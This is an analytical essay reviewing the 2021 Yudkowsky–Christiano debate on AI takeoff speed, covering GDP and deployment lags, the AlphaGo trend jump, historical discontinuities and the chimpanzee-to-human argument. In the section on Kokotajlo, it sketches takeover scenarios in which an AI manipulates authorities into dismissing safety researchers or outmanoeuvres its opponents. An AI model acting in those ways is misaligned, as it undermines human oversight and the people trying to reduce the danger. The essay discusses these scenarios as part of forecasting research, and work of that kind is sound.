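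Ajeya Cotra similarly argued that companies could put AI into their back-end operations without asking anybody's permission. Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its AI chips, programmers were starting to use Codex for routine code, and no regulator had stopped either. She thought huge gains could come entirely from industries that seldom deal with the public, such as manufacturing, shipping, and hardware and software design. Yudkowsky replied that the gains from sharing out work among chips soon reach a limit, whereas a much better Codex could be useful in many places. Cotra agreed, but she had used the chip example only to show that companies didn't need permission for such uses, and they probably wouldn't need it for better AI either.

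Christiano also thought it improbable that the whole world would refuse to build. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world refuses open borders, and that its regulators copy one another's mistakes almost exactly. But immigration seems a poor guide to factories. Voters in most rich countries have strong feelings about who may settle there, while governments compete to attract chip plants with tax breaks, and a plant needs only one willing government.

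Yudkowsky then partly conceded the point. World output had never seemed very relevant to him, because he thought that doubling the hardware might bring AGI forward by only about three months (Christiano guessed about a year). But if much more effective AI were adopted throughout the chip manufacturing cycle, with no other bottleneck, that would be "a much more material element of a foom cycle" than he usually envisioned. He gave the example of a world where output rises by only 10%, because the production of computing capacity had been 2.5% of the economy and then quadrupled.

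Strictly, the quadrupling adds 7.5% to world output, far short of the four-year doubling in Christiano's own test. If the rest of the economy stood still, a sector that began at 2.5% of output would have to grow 41-fold to double the total, or about 2.5-fold every year for four years. Christiano expected the production and development of hardware and software to make up 10 to 20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement. Starting from the same 2.5%, that sector would reach 20% after growing almost tenfold, and total output would then be only 22% higher.

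Christiano could therefore be right about which sectors grow first and still fail his own test. The calculation doesn't refute him, because he expected other industries to grow too, but it does show why the two men came closest to agreeing when they stopped talking about the whole economy. An industry that quadruples its production of computing power makes the next AI easier to build, regardless of what happens in sectors such as housing.

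### Shulman's tour of the American economy

Carl Shulman gave Yudkowsky the most detailed reply, on the evening of 21 September. He opened it, in *Shulman and Yudkowsky*, by saying he did not believe that regulation stifles every large boost to output. He went through the official breakdown of American GDP by industry and asked what would prevent automation in each.

| Part of the economy | Size Shulman gave | Why he expected AI to get in |
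|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | The law allows robotic factories, and firms can build them in friendly places. The limit is which tasks robots do cheaply enough. |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | AI could do much of the selling and management. |
| Restaurants, groceries and hotels | About $1 trillion | Software may take orders and track stock, and that work is worth hundreds of billions. |
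| Software | Nearly $500 billion | Hardly any rules apply to how companies write it. |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | Amazon already used many robots, and weak robotics software held it back. |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Regulators had allowed Tesla's Autopilot and seemed keen on cars about as safe as human drivers. |
| Construction | Hundreds of billions | Builders would profit from doing more efficiently whatever the law lets them build. |

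Shulman thought AI could also enter the protected professions. A licensed doctor or lawyer could serve many more people by mechanically passing on a machine's advice. Very charismatic chatbots could work in sales, or coach unskilled workers through skilled manual jobs. He thought large numbers of such chatbots would more than double GDP, even with strong Baumol effects.

Those effects, named after the economist William Baumol, are the best reason to doubt the total. When one part of the economy becomes far more productive, people and money shift towards the parts that haven't. Suppose that half of all work becomes ten times as productive, and that people still buy the products of both halves in the old proportions. Output then rises to only about 1.8 times its old level, because about nine workers in ten end up in the half that hasn't improved. Even infinite productivity in the automated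 half would only double output, so a sector's size shows how much there is to automate but not how much automating it would raise output. Real consumers are more flexible than this example assumes, but it shows that AI has to reach much of the economy before Shulman's conclusion follows.

Yudkowsky asked what the same style of reasoning would have predicted early in 2020, rather than going through the sectors one by one. He thought it would have led people to expect that, with so many different governments in the world, some would let companies build factories for mRNA vaccines well before approval and sell the doses to countries such as Israel at high prices. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of industries, and that regulators had still moved dramatically faster than normal, though abysmally by any reasonable standard. He had correctly bet that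 vaccine approval and deployment would be faster than ever before, but had lost an even-odds bet on whether the United States would control the pandemic.

Readers argued about this in the comments on the LessWrong version of Shulman and Yudkowsky. One objected that Americans had produced a vaccine against the 1957 influenza in about five months, compared with about 11 months in 2020. Another replied that influenza vaccines are a special case. Among the other important vaccines on a list he cited, the quickest to go from research to distribution was the rabies vaccine, which took four years.

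Another reader raised a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's analogy. Governments would have had to override their own rules to get vaccines early, but most of the opportunities on Shulman's list involve no such rule. That seems right, and it means the vaccine story is evidence only about medicine and a few similar fields. But a different reader wondered whether some industries look unregulated only because nobody has yet come close to transforming them with computers, and a survey of the law as it stood in 2021 can't settle that.

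Yudkowsky also complained that Shulman had listed many optimistic factors without indicating how much to allow for disasters. Shulman replied that the data already reflected disasters, since past growth and past AI progress both happened in a world with a normal rate of insanity and mistakes. AI could therefore be expected to suffer a "historically typical haircut" and still be very big. Cotra made much the same point the next day. The argument is a good defence of extending an existing trend, but the boom Shulman expected would have departed from the existing trend, at least in GDP. Yudkowsky pointed out that he was the one predicting business as usual for GDP.

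His argument was stronger for particular industries. If Amazon's warehouse costs fell to a tenth, he said, the company would not be able to ship ten times as much. If warehousing makes up a tenth of the price of a parcel, that saving lowers the price by only 9%. Shulman replied that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had plenty of market share to win. But sales that Amazon takes from other shops add nothing to total output.

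Yudkowsky had expected AI translation to take off after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, because he saw strong economic reasons for people to want it. It hadn't, and he took this as a warning against trusting scenarios because they sound sensible. Shulman put the existing translation industry at tens of billions of dollars a year, but thought that AI translators that finally worked would create hundreds of billions in annual value, partly by making it easier to outsource work abroad. Yudkowsky did not rule this out. He would not be shocked if the next model made good translation common, but he would be much more impressed if people then moved to better jobs because of it.

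### What the quiet years can show

A deployment lag is the time between when somebody could use a technology profitably and when enough people use it to affect the economy. In his essay, Christiano predicts that the lag will shrink as AI improves, so that AI of intermediate power takes an intermediate time to spread. Shulman supported this prediction by arguing that better AI can help manage its own introduction and depends less on human workers to do what it cannot. Yudkowsky expected the lag to stay long until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission.

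A hypothetical example shows how much deployment lags matter. Suppose AI could add 1% to world output this year if everybody used it fully, and that this potential doubles every year. In five years it will be 32%. If use trails capability by five years, AI will then be adding only 1% to output, up from 0.5% the year before, a change well within the normal variation of growth. If use of the same AI trails by one year, the gain will be 16%, up from 8%, and the economy will be growing about three times as fast as usual.

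Flat output can therefore mean either that AI is weak or that it is strong but little used. In the years before a boom, Christiano and Yudkowsky would expect much the same statistics. Christiano noticed this problem late on the first evening, when he said his main update was that Yudkowsky might expect a world-ending AI to come out of nowhere, but not a hugely profitable one, because of bureaucracy and general sluggishness. This removed most of their measurable disagreements, since money was the only general way Christiano knew to tell whether a technology was a big deal. Because of the lag, a quiet economy would neither refute Yudkowsky's view nor count as a success for it.

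Yudkowsky and Christiano did find some things that would count as evidence. Yudkowsky said that if Tesla were preparing a factory that could duplicate itself, including its mines, chips and solar panels, everyone would clearly be living in "the Paulverse", his name for the world as Christiano saw it. Christiano expected automated factories and robots that halved the human work in manufacturing well before that. He would be surprised if companies replaced half their workers and their costs did not fall by roughly the wages saved. Such a result would suggest that something other than a lack of capable AI was holding the economy back.

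Spending on AI is also less affected by the lag than output is, because companies can invest in a technology before their customers have found a use for it. Yudkowsky said that an observer should start leaning weakly towards Christiano once a single AGI project cost more than $50 billion. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence might favour Christiano by about 20 to 1, which would move someone from even odds to 95% confidence. Christiano estimated that the whole effort, including chips and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion, though he gave this estimate after reading Yudkowsky's remark about that figure. He thought a fast takeoff became significantly more likely the lower the true cost was.

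Christiano said it would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view if AI "looks really smart but it's just not adding much value". Slow growth of the AI industry would also count heavily for Yudkowsky, even if Yudkowsky did not predict it, because Christiano was forecasting a rise to absurd levels. Christiano also ruled out a giant project in which Google automated itself with little effect outside the company, at least before the four-year doubling. He thought a year of 10% world growth was very likely before any disaster. Yudkowsky agreed that such a year would look like the beginning of Christiano's story if AI was clearly the cause and the world was not just recovering from a pandemic.

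Software is so far the clearest case of quick adoption, since AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. This fits Christiano and Cotra's expectation that AI would spread first through research and back-end work. But Yudkowsky had also made an exception for coding, so its rapid adoption is weak evidence of whether hospitals and construction firms will follow. It does make a long lag within AI research seem unlikely, and a lag there would have affected the speed of takeoff most.

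### Is output the right thing to measure?

Daniel Kokotajlo had already argued against using GDP at all before the conversations began. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he wrote that people who worry about AI should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. Some AI abilities would speed up growth and others would lead to the point of no return, each after its own delay. Anyone who uses growth as a warning has to show that the two sets of abilities arrive together and that the delays are similar, and he did not think anybody had.

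There are several ways AI could become dangerous before it transforms the economy. Kokotajlo reasoned that to speed up the world economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and beat established rivals. Meanwhile, a single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run might become the power behind a political faction. It would not need to defeat an army, because its opposition at the time was a small group of researchers and bloggers. Persuading the authorities that this group was too paranoid might be enough. Governments might also hoard their best AI in a new cold war, in which case it would add very little to anyone's sales.

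Kokotajlo found a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thought it was already too late for anyone else to change the outcome easily. Yet world output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that growth was already accelerating by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth would presumably speed up there first, but he thought most of his argument still held. Human conquest by sea is a rather distant parallel to anything an AI might do, and Kokotajlo himself had warned against relying on the analogy.

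Two of his scenarios show that Christiano's test can go wrong in either direction. In the first, weaker AI is already highly profitable and everybody is alarmed. People have had smaller accidents to learn from and many competitors have similar systems, but new products take years to spread. Growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300%, so the test counts this as a fast takeoff even though people had plenty of warning. In the second, a government and a tech company requisition the country's main computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the test counts this as a slow takeoff even though people had hardly any warning.

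The second scenario is more awkward for Christiano because it doesn't rely on Yudkowsky's low opinion of regulators. Even a real boom might come too late to serve as a warning. Kokotajlo considered the obvious objection that there are many more ways to be useful than to take over the world, so some growth ought to come first. He replied that a noticeable acceleration might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then it could easily have learned the few that a takeover requires. Neither he nor his opponents had evidence for whether the true figure was that high or lower.

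He was more receptive to using the market value of the leading AI projects, which he thought a significantly better proxy than world output. Investors can react to profits that are still years away, so share prices might rise while regulators were still deciding what to allow. Christiano expected something like this. He thought that by the time AI took over its own improvement, a perceptive outsider would value hardware and software companies at 80% or more of the economy, even though they would still account for at most a fifth of output. But prices can also rise for other reasons. Yudkowsky pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin had both soared without much effect on housing or steel.

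Later writers mostly tried to separate AI's abilities from its economic effects. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a post written after the release of ChatGPT, proposes a new term for a world that has very strong AI tools without everybody getting rich. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* made the same distinction. Evidence that regulation will blunt AI's effect on the economy, he argued, should make people expect a slow takeoff without economic consequences rather than a sudden takeoff.

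Tom Davidson's model, in which takeoff begins once AI can do 20% of human work, makes the same distinction. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* counts the work AI could readily automate, whether or not anybody has automated it. This measure removes most of the deployment lag, but somebody has to judge what AI "could readily" do, and Christiano and Yudkowsky would have disagreed about that too. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power to train as an AI at the 20% starting point.

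GDP has the advantage of being published every quarter, but it is less solid than it looks. "Real GDP is not a quantity", as the Stanford economist Phil Trammell puts it in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*. Statisticians have to add up haircuts, steel and software, and they weight each by its price. If competition makes an AI service nearly free, it will count for very little in the total even if people use it all day.

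## Crowded industry or odd prototype? AlphaGo, the Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb

Late on the first night, Yudkowsky suggested that even if AI earned trillions before it became dangerous, the money might go to the wrong projects. He wrote that important technologies often begin as odd prototypes in a big field, because the people with money are exploring something else. His examples were the Wright brothers' aeroplane, compared with all spending on machines for travel, and the first atomic pile and bomb, compared with all military research.

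A week later he asked whether AGI is more like an innovation or a performance figure for an entire industry, and Christiano agreed that this was their disagreement. Christiano thought that innovations rarely have big effects when they first appear, and that by the time they matter, a lot of people are working on them and progress has become fairly predictable. He considered deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, a stereotypical case of an industry scaling up.

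If Christiano was right, jumps should be common where few people work and little is at stake, and they should shrink as a field grows. He said that within a few years, he would be very surprised by a clever idea worth as much as a fourfold increase in computing power. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 network design behind the GPT models. Christiano looked up the original paper and read its results as showing that the transformer needed about 100 times less computing power for English-to-German translation and about 10 times less for English-to-French.

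He admitted that this surprised him and was evidence against his view. But he kept the prediction because he thought the transformer was a much smaller jump than AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. He expected later jumps to be smaller still. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and he had just found that one of them was bigger than he thought. He said it would be a significant strike against his view if DeepMind beat Google's other AI lab at translation the next year with a tenth of the computing power. If teams of 10 or 20 people made hundredfold savings shortly before AI transformed the world, that would be very far from anything he expected.

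### How far ahead was AlphaGo?

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Yudkowsky thought this win broke the trend and had caught gradualists off guard. Christiano thought a large laboratory had entered what had mostly been a hobby. On 21 September 2021 he tried to measure the jump.

In Go, the weaker player can be given extra stones on the board before play starts to make the match even, so the number of stones measures the gap in skill. Elo ratings measure the same gap from game results. A player rated d points above another is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, which is 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400. Christiano used DeepMind's conversion of 230 points to a stone, so a player one stone stronger is expected to win 79%.

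By Christiano's account, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and in 2012 the best were strong amateurs. About four years later, the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui, was four or five stones stronger, almost exactly on trend. More computing power then took it past the best humans. The break from the trend came with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned by playing against itself (Christiano called it AlphaZero, the name of its successor). It gained about eight stones more. He concluded that DeepMind had got about six years ahead of schedule, or at least five years ahead of the nearest competition.

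Yudkowsky distrusted Christiano's use of stones to measure Go strength. He said that anyone who could search the past for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable would probably find one, and he asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps. He thought Elo was the obvious measure. He also doubted that the 2012 programs had been so strong, except perhaps under special conditions such as timed games. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, so it had not been made in hindsight, and that his "stones" were already Elo differences under another name, but he redid the calculation anyway.

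| | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the 2012 programs | 12–13 stones | 3,200 Elo points |
| Earlier rate of progress | 1 stone a year | 200 Elo points a year |
| Lead over the trend | 7–10 years | 11 years |
| Part due to more hardware | about 3 years | at least 2 years |
| Christiano's conclusion | 5–6 years ahead | 7–9 years, then about 10 |

The change of measure made little difference, since 3,200 points is about 14 stones. The lead grew mostly because Christiano assumed a slower trend and gave less credit to hardware. No one can observe a gap of 3,200 points directly, because the weaker program would win about one game in 100 million. DeepMind instead added up many smaller gaps, partly between versions of its own program, and Christiano thought this method inflated the total. He still settled on a lead of about ten years in a later note, and agreed that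 ten was a lot more than five.

Yudkowsky had been closer on the size of the jump. A week earlier Christiano had described such jumps as "more like a few years". But Christiano's account of the cause holds up better. Hardly anyone had put money into Go, so his view allows a large jump there. Chess had received much more work. Yudkowsky vaguely expected a jump in the chess graph too, but he couldn't recall anybody saying at the time that progress had risen above the trend.

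Yudkowsky replied that fields look empty only afterwards. Companies were spending billions on "Better Software" in 2015, but no other team of about 15 people with Google's chips behind it was trying to build anything like AlphaGo. A commenter on LessWrong later sharpened the objection. Flight in 1903 was an uncrowded field if it means heavier-than-air flight, but not if it includes balloons and airships. If a small group built a world-ending AI with some Technology X, a defender of Christiano could always say that Technology X had been uncrowded. The commenter also suggested defining the field by what the AI has to do. An AI that transforms the world would have to be good at science, and plenty of people were already trying to do science with AI. Defining the field this way makes Christiano's claim testable, but only if people name the task beforehand.

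### Thiel's secrets

The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secret" for something important and discoverable that few people know, which gives them an edge. He thinks progress is slow partly because people have stopped believing in secrets. On 15 September Yudkowsky wrote that "Takeoff Speeds" describes a world with no secrets about how to build AGI. In that world, nobody can spend $1 billion on the key approach before somebody else has spent $100 million on it, so many powerful groups must know which approach it is, know that it will be profitable, and act at once. Yudkowsky did not think Earth resembled such a world, though he had written fiction set in one, where mRNA vaccine factories stand ready before a pandemic because investors worked out that they would be profitable.

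Yudkowsky didn't rule out that AGI might come from an established, lucrative industry in which dozens of competitors add small improvements, as they do in chipmaking. Even in chipmaking, he noted, the Taiwanese company TSMC had a lead over its rivals, as Intel had before it. He objected that Christiano treated such an industry as the default, when it would be a drastic change from the AI research of 2021.

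Christiano, who hadn't read Thiel, answered that making anything valuable generally takes a lot of work and that bigger rewards generally draw in more people. Either belief would help his case, and he was surer of the first. Yudkowsky agreed that many things take a lot of work, but said the conclusion also requires several parties to invest $10 billion each before anyone invests $100 billion, and those smaller investments to buy large benefits. He said some advances take 20 people or 200, and core research teams often stop working well once they have more than about 50 people.

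Holden Karnofsky argued that although Thiel had been a phenomenal investor, none of the start-ups he had backed to remake the physical world had come close to its original vision. SpaceX, which Thiel's fund backed in 2008, is a possible counterexample. Karnofsky's broader worry was that if he gave more than a 5% chance to the kind of jump Yudkowsky described, he did not see how to avoid giving as much to countless start-ups with equally plausible stories.

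On 28 September, Yudkowsky made another argument, based on a story he had heard about Steve Jobs. Jobs searched hard for a successor with 90% of his talent and couldn't find one, although he could offer almost any sum and had billions of people to choose from. If so few people come close to the most talented, Yudkowsky reasoned, even fewer AI projects should come close to the best one, because there are far fewer projects and they are less alike. Richard Ngo asked for a source, which was Yudkowsky's memory of a conversation. Ngo also said that Apple's share price looked very healthy.

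Carl Shulman thought that ordinary statistics explained the case anyway. People who are exceptional in several ways are extremely rare. About one person in 100 million is in the top 1% on four unrelated traits, so about 80 such people are alive. Adding a fifth trait brings the expected number below one. Shulman said that data on incomes, market shares and innovation suggest that a technological leader will be months to a few years ahead of its followers, often with one clearly dominant firm. He had long argued against Robin Hanson, who expected a more even field. But a lead of a few years is a problem for Christiano only if those years matter as much as Yudkowsky thought the final years would.

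### The aeroplane, the bomb, AlphaFold and Bitcoin

Christiano said that AI would be like computers, cars, solar panels or "basically anything else", and that Yudkowsky was saying it would be like nuclear weapons. He asked for other examples of technologies with such a sudden impact. Yudkowsky had offered several on the first day, and the two men mostly agreed on the facts of each.

The Wright Flyer flew in 1903, and its predecessors had not flown at all. Yudkowsky thought this settled whether progress could be abrupt. Christiano replied that somebody had to make the Flyer much better before it was important, which was why so few people had bothered with it. Ajeya Cotra explained that Christiano expected smooth progress in things many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in the height of the highest flight. She said he thought the AI that would transform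 the world had already had its first flight. Nate Soares suggested that this first flight was AlexNet, and that everything since corresponded to the long development from the Flyer to the airliner. Yudkowsky thought the first flight of the AI that mattered was still to come.

Christiano treated the atomic bomb as the outer limit of the plausible, a case where somebody could spend $100 billion for a chance at overwhelming power, but he thought it fell far short of what Yudkowsky expected from AI. By his account, the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have made nuclear weapons significantly better value than conventional ones, but not insanely so. He also considered it no coincidence that the bomb came from the United States, which he estimated was buying about 35% of the world's munitions. But the project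 took only a couple of per cent of world munitions spending, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of a decisive prototype in a small corner of a huge field. Yudkowsky remarked that plotting destruction against the whole arms industry's spending could make the bomb look like business as usual too.

AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is harder for Christiano to explain. It shocked specialists in 2020 even though the first AlphaFold had already shocked them. Yudkowsky guessed that about 20 deep-learning researchers had built it. He imagined that one to three less impressive researchers had worked on the problem before, and guessed that they would not have matched it even with a thousand times the computing power. Christiano counted it as a point against his view, but not a large one, because he expected DeepMind's effort to turn out to be large compared with everyone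 else's. He also guessed that its value was small. Two of its makers have since shared a Nobel Prize, which is much stronger evidence of scientific value than of economic value.

An unknown person or group released Bitcoin in 2009 with no industry behind it. It took about 12 years to reach a market value of a trillion dollars, and by then it had an industry of miners and exchanges. Yudkowsky was right that it started in a neglected area, and Christiano was right that a strange invention can take a long time to become a big one. Christiano thought Bitcoin was still small compared with the AI of 2021.

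### Why should the first version be weak?

Rob Bensinger could not see what any of these cases had to do with AI. He argued that whether a program could reason about science as well as people do and run on affordable hardware is a fact about computation, on which the history of steamships has no bearing. He also argued that impact is not a category in nature, and that the power of the first aeroplane, the first atomic bomb and the first AGI depends on how flight, chain reactions and intelligence work. He could understand somebody studying GPT-3 and concluding that it already thought like a small human, but he couldn't see how a list of low-impact inventions made a sudden AGI "bonkers", as Christiano had called Yudkowsky's models.

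He compared the problem to that of somebody in 1800 who hears from an alien that new physics will one day allow bombs that destroy cities. To estimate their power, that person should do what physics they can rather than reason from the first telescope. He also saw little use in the low rate at which inventions in general take over the world, because intelligence had already done so once, through humans. Likewise, a customer already standing in a bookshop should not worry that most shops don't sell books.

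Shulman answered that people have explored a vast number of ideas, including in computer science, and that big leaps without weaker predecessors have been very rare. He expected AI to speed up its own development wildly in any case, so supposing that somebody would also find a massive algorithmic leap at just that moment added a "separate, additional miracle". This is a good argument if the speed-up would happen without the leap. But in Yudkowsky's picture the leap causes the speed-up, so he assumes only one miracle.

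Rohin Shah thought that a regularity could be evidence even if nobody knew the reason for it. If a random sentence generator produces the claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her house, someone who knows nothing about Alice can reasonably give it a probability below 10%. That probability should rise a lot if they learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. By the same reasoning, if one technology in 20 has made a sudden jump in its effects, 5% is a fair starting estimate of the chance that AI will. New physics would have been a reason to go higher for the atomic bomb. Shah saw no equivalent reason for AI because, unlike Yudkowsky, he did not think the human brain was a different kind of thing from a neural network.

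Ngo added that history might also show how rare great leaps of insight are, and whether people tend to overrate new inventions. Bensinger replied that neither fact would help anyone in 1800 calculate the yield of a bomb.

Bensinger seems right that no law about inventions limits how powerful a first version can be. But Christiano's argument only needed the gap between the first AGI and whatever people already had by then to be small. An AGI could be very powerful from the start and still be only slightly ahead of rival systems if enough other groups had been working on nearly the same thing.

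### A survey of sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* was the main attempt to count sudden jumps. It covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, and measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the record length for bridges had been growing by two metres a year and a new bridge beat the trend by 200 metres, that would be a jump of 100 years. AI Impacts called jumps of at least ten years substantial and jumps of at least 100 years large. Christiano's first figure for Go is too small to count as substantial, and his revised figure only just qualifies.

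Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. Sixty-three separate events caused 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced a large jump that was also robust, meaning it clearly departed from the earlier trend. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), each of these ten events added more to some measure than another century of progress on the previous trend would have.

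The list begins with the Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC and includes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. That flight fits both men's accounts. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years without shortening the ocean crossing, and then the first one able to make the trip was far faster than any ship. The list also includes nuclear weapons, with a jump that Discover magazine put at about 6,000 years, but it leaves out AlexNet.

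Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky can treat the totals as a frequency, because the investigators were looking for jumps. According to Discover, they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, describes how cases were filtered. Someone had to suspect a jump and tell the group, and the case had to survive some quick research before anyone collected data and did calculations. Sempere instead went through 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12 of them, or 24%. If a third of those qualified as large and robust, the rate would be four in 50, or 8%, which he thought might still be too high.

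Replying to Sempere's figure of 24%, Shah suggested a much lower number for AI, perhaps 5%, because people had been working on AI for 60 years and had probably found many of the easy improvements. A jump right around human level is also a more specific prediction than a jump at some point in the technology's history. If 8% of technologies make one large jump in a century, and that jump is equally likely to fall in any decade, the chance for a given decade is 0.8%. Yudkowsky would object that he had a reason to expect the jump at that point and wasn't picking a decade at random, and his main evidence was human evolution.

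In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace also warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the methods involve many judgements. She lists 48 further events that were at least ten years, and often 100, ahead of her best guess of the trend, but the trends were too unclear to make this remarkable. Some of the clear jumps hardly mattered. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918, fired shells about six times as high as any man-made object had gone before, but had little military effect. Christiano's claim was about measures that many people are working hard to improve, and the survey's totals do not separate these from the rest.

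### Where the advances of 2024 to 2026 came from

The main AI advances of these years came from the crowded centre of the field. The biggest change of method was to train language models by trial and error to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published a description of its training. Google and Anthropic had released similar models by early 2025. Researchers had been using trial-and-error training for decades, and had shown in 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps. OpenAI had a secret in Thiel's sense, but the lead it gave was nearer the bottom of Shulman's range.

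DeepSeek was much smaller than its American rivals, but it is a poor example for Yudkowsky because it was doing the same thing as they were. The industry's origins support him better. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, few others were willing to bet heavily on simply making language models larger, and the industry of 2026 grew out of that somewhat eccentric project. The project's first products were weak, though, as Christiano would expect.

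Yudkowsky had allowed for a crowded industry from the first night, when he said the preliminaries could all happen as Christiano described and the dangerous prototype could still appear alongside them. These years therefore support Christiano on how ordinary AI progress works, but are weaker evidence about how it ends. Yudkowsky also expected at least one more big insight before AGI, and perhaps two to four. Training models to reason might be one of them, but he and Christiano probably would not have agreed that it was. In September 2021 they couldn't agree whether learning how to train deep networks had taken one big insight or many small ones.

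## The chimpanzee-to-human transition as evidence

Yudkowsky had many examples of sudden jumps, but he thought only the chimpanzee-to-human transition revealed how intelligence works. When Christiano asked for historical cases in his essay, Yudkowsky answered with a list that began and ended with humans and chimpanzees.

The human and chimpanzee lines split some six or seven million years ago, perhaps 300,000 generations. Natural selection improves a brain by spreading one helpful gene variant after another, so Yudkowsky reasoned that the list of important changes in that time can't be very long. The changes spread because they helped with Stone Age tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals. People with much the same brains later mastered metallurgy, nuclear physics and everything else that a nuclear reactor requires, though none of their ancestors had left more children by being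 good at metallurgy or nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change to something like a chimpanzee's brain can bring many fields within reach at once, including fields that played no part in selecting the change. The participants called the mechanism behind this a core of generality. If natural selection could reach such a design in small steps, AI developers might reach one too.

This shows that designs of that kind exist, but not that developers will find one before they build something weaker that is still worth a lot of money. Yudkowsky accepted that other kinds of machine might come first and be around for a few years, but said that "humans don't get any less possible". The step about the short list is also less certain than it sounds. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and although most of those differences do nothing, nobody knows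 how many of the rest affect the brain.

### Selection for fitness, design for usefulness

Christiano had replied to this argument in advance, in a passage of his 2018 essay that Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution never selected them for it. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants soon. The benefits of culture come much later and go mostly to the group, while the individual who passes on a skill barely benefits. A trait that nobody is optimising can change abruptly as a by-product of something else, which happens all the time in human technology. But AI developers do optimise for usefulness. If a little generality makes a system a little more useful, they will add it early, so usefulness should increase fairly smoothly.

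Christiano also put a limit on how much anyone could learn from the human case. Suppose his explanation has a probability p of being right, and that if it is right, the human leap would have happened whether or not intelligence is naturally jumpy. Then the leap had a probability of at least p even if intelligence isn't jumpy, so seeing it can multiply the odds of jumpy intelligence by at most 1/p. Someone who initially gives jumpy intelligence a 10% chance, and Christiano's explanation a 50% chance, should raise the chance of jumpy intelligence to no more than 18%. If they give his explanation only a 5% chance, the limit is 69%.

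Yudkowsky more or less answered that the right figure for p is low, since theories that require explaining away a few contradictory data points often have poor prior odds. He agreed that designing for generality should change the curve somewhat, but Christiano hadn't drawn the new curve. Yudkowsky thought a proper reply would start from the returns to better brains that he had inferred from hominid history in his 2013 report, change what is being selected, and show that smooth growth follows. Christiano had only pointed out that conditions would be different and then gone back to expecting smoothness. Yudkowsky saw this as asking for a specific miracle, in which developers find something general enough to double the world economy and then go four years without finding anything general enough to end the world. The complaint is fair, though Yudkowsky hadn't drawn a curve for AI either.

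Ngo had tried to supply some of the missing detail before the chats began. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two questions: whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. Ngo put the probability of yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second. A commenter multiplied these and said he should be 85% confident that the reply fails. Ngo said he had changed his view only slightly, because he becomes less sure with each further level of an argument that it is still about the right thing.

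His doubts about the first question came partly from simulations of how skills spread. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability q, a chain of learners lasts on average 1/(1 − q) steps, which is 10 steps at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Culture could therefore become valuable quite abruptly in a species whose memory and attention improve steadily, even if selection had favoured culture all along. He put 40% on this explanation of why other animals lack culture, 45% on Christiano's explanation that selection neglected it, and the remaining 15% on cultural skills just being complicated to evolve. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to teach than others, so each would cross its threshold at a different time and the total number of skills might still rise smoothly.

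On the second question, Ngo suspected that AI researchers spend long periods pursuing the wrong ideas while computing power accumulates, so the right idea has a large effect when somebody finally has it. Rohin Shah thought this missed the point of Christiano's reply, which depends on what people select for, not on how cleverly they do it. He compared natural selection to a student who works on physics for years, then needs abstract algebra and learns it startlingly fast. Her skill at algebra jumps sharply while her skill at physics doesn't, but nobody would say she had been bad at learning algebra before then, because she hadn't been trying to learn it.

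### Bigger brains or better ones?

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. On 21 September, Ajeya Cotra asked Yudkowsky what he would change his mind about if brain size turned out to explain most of the difference between the two species. He said he would change his mind about quite a lot. If hominids had simply added more of the same and got predictable returns, he said, intelligence would be less frightening and his views on AI takeoff would change.

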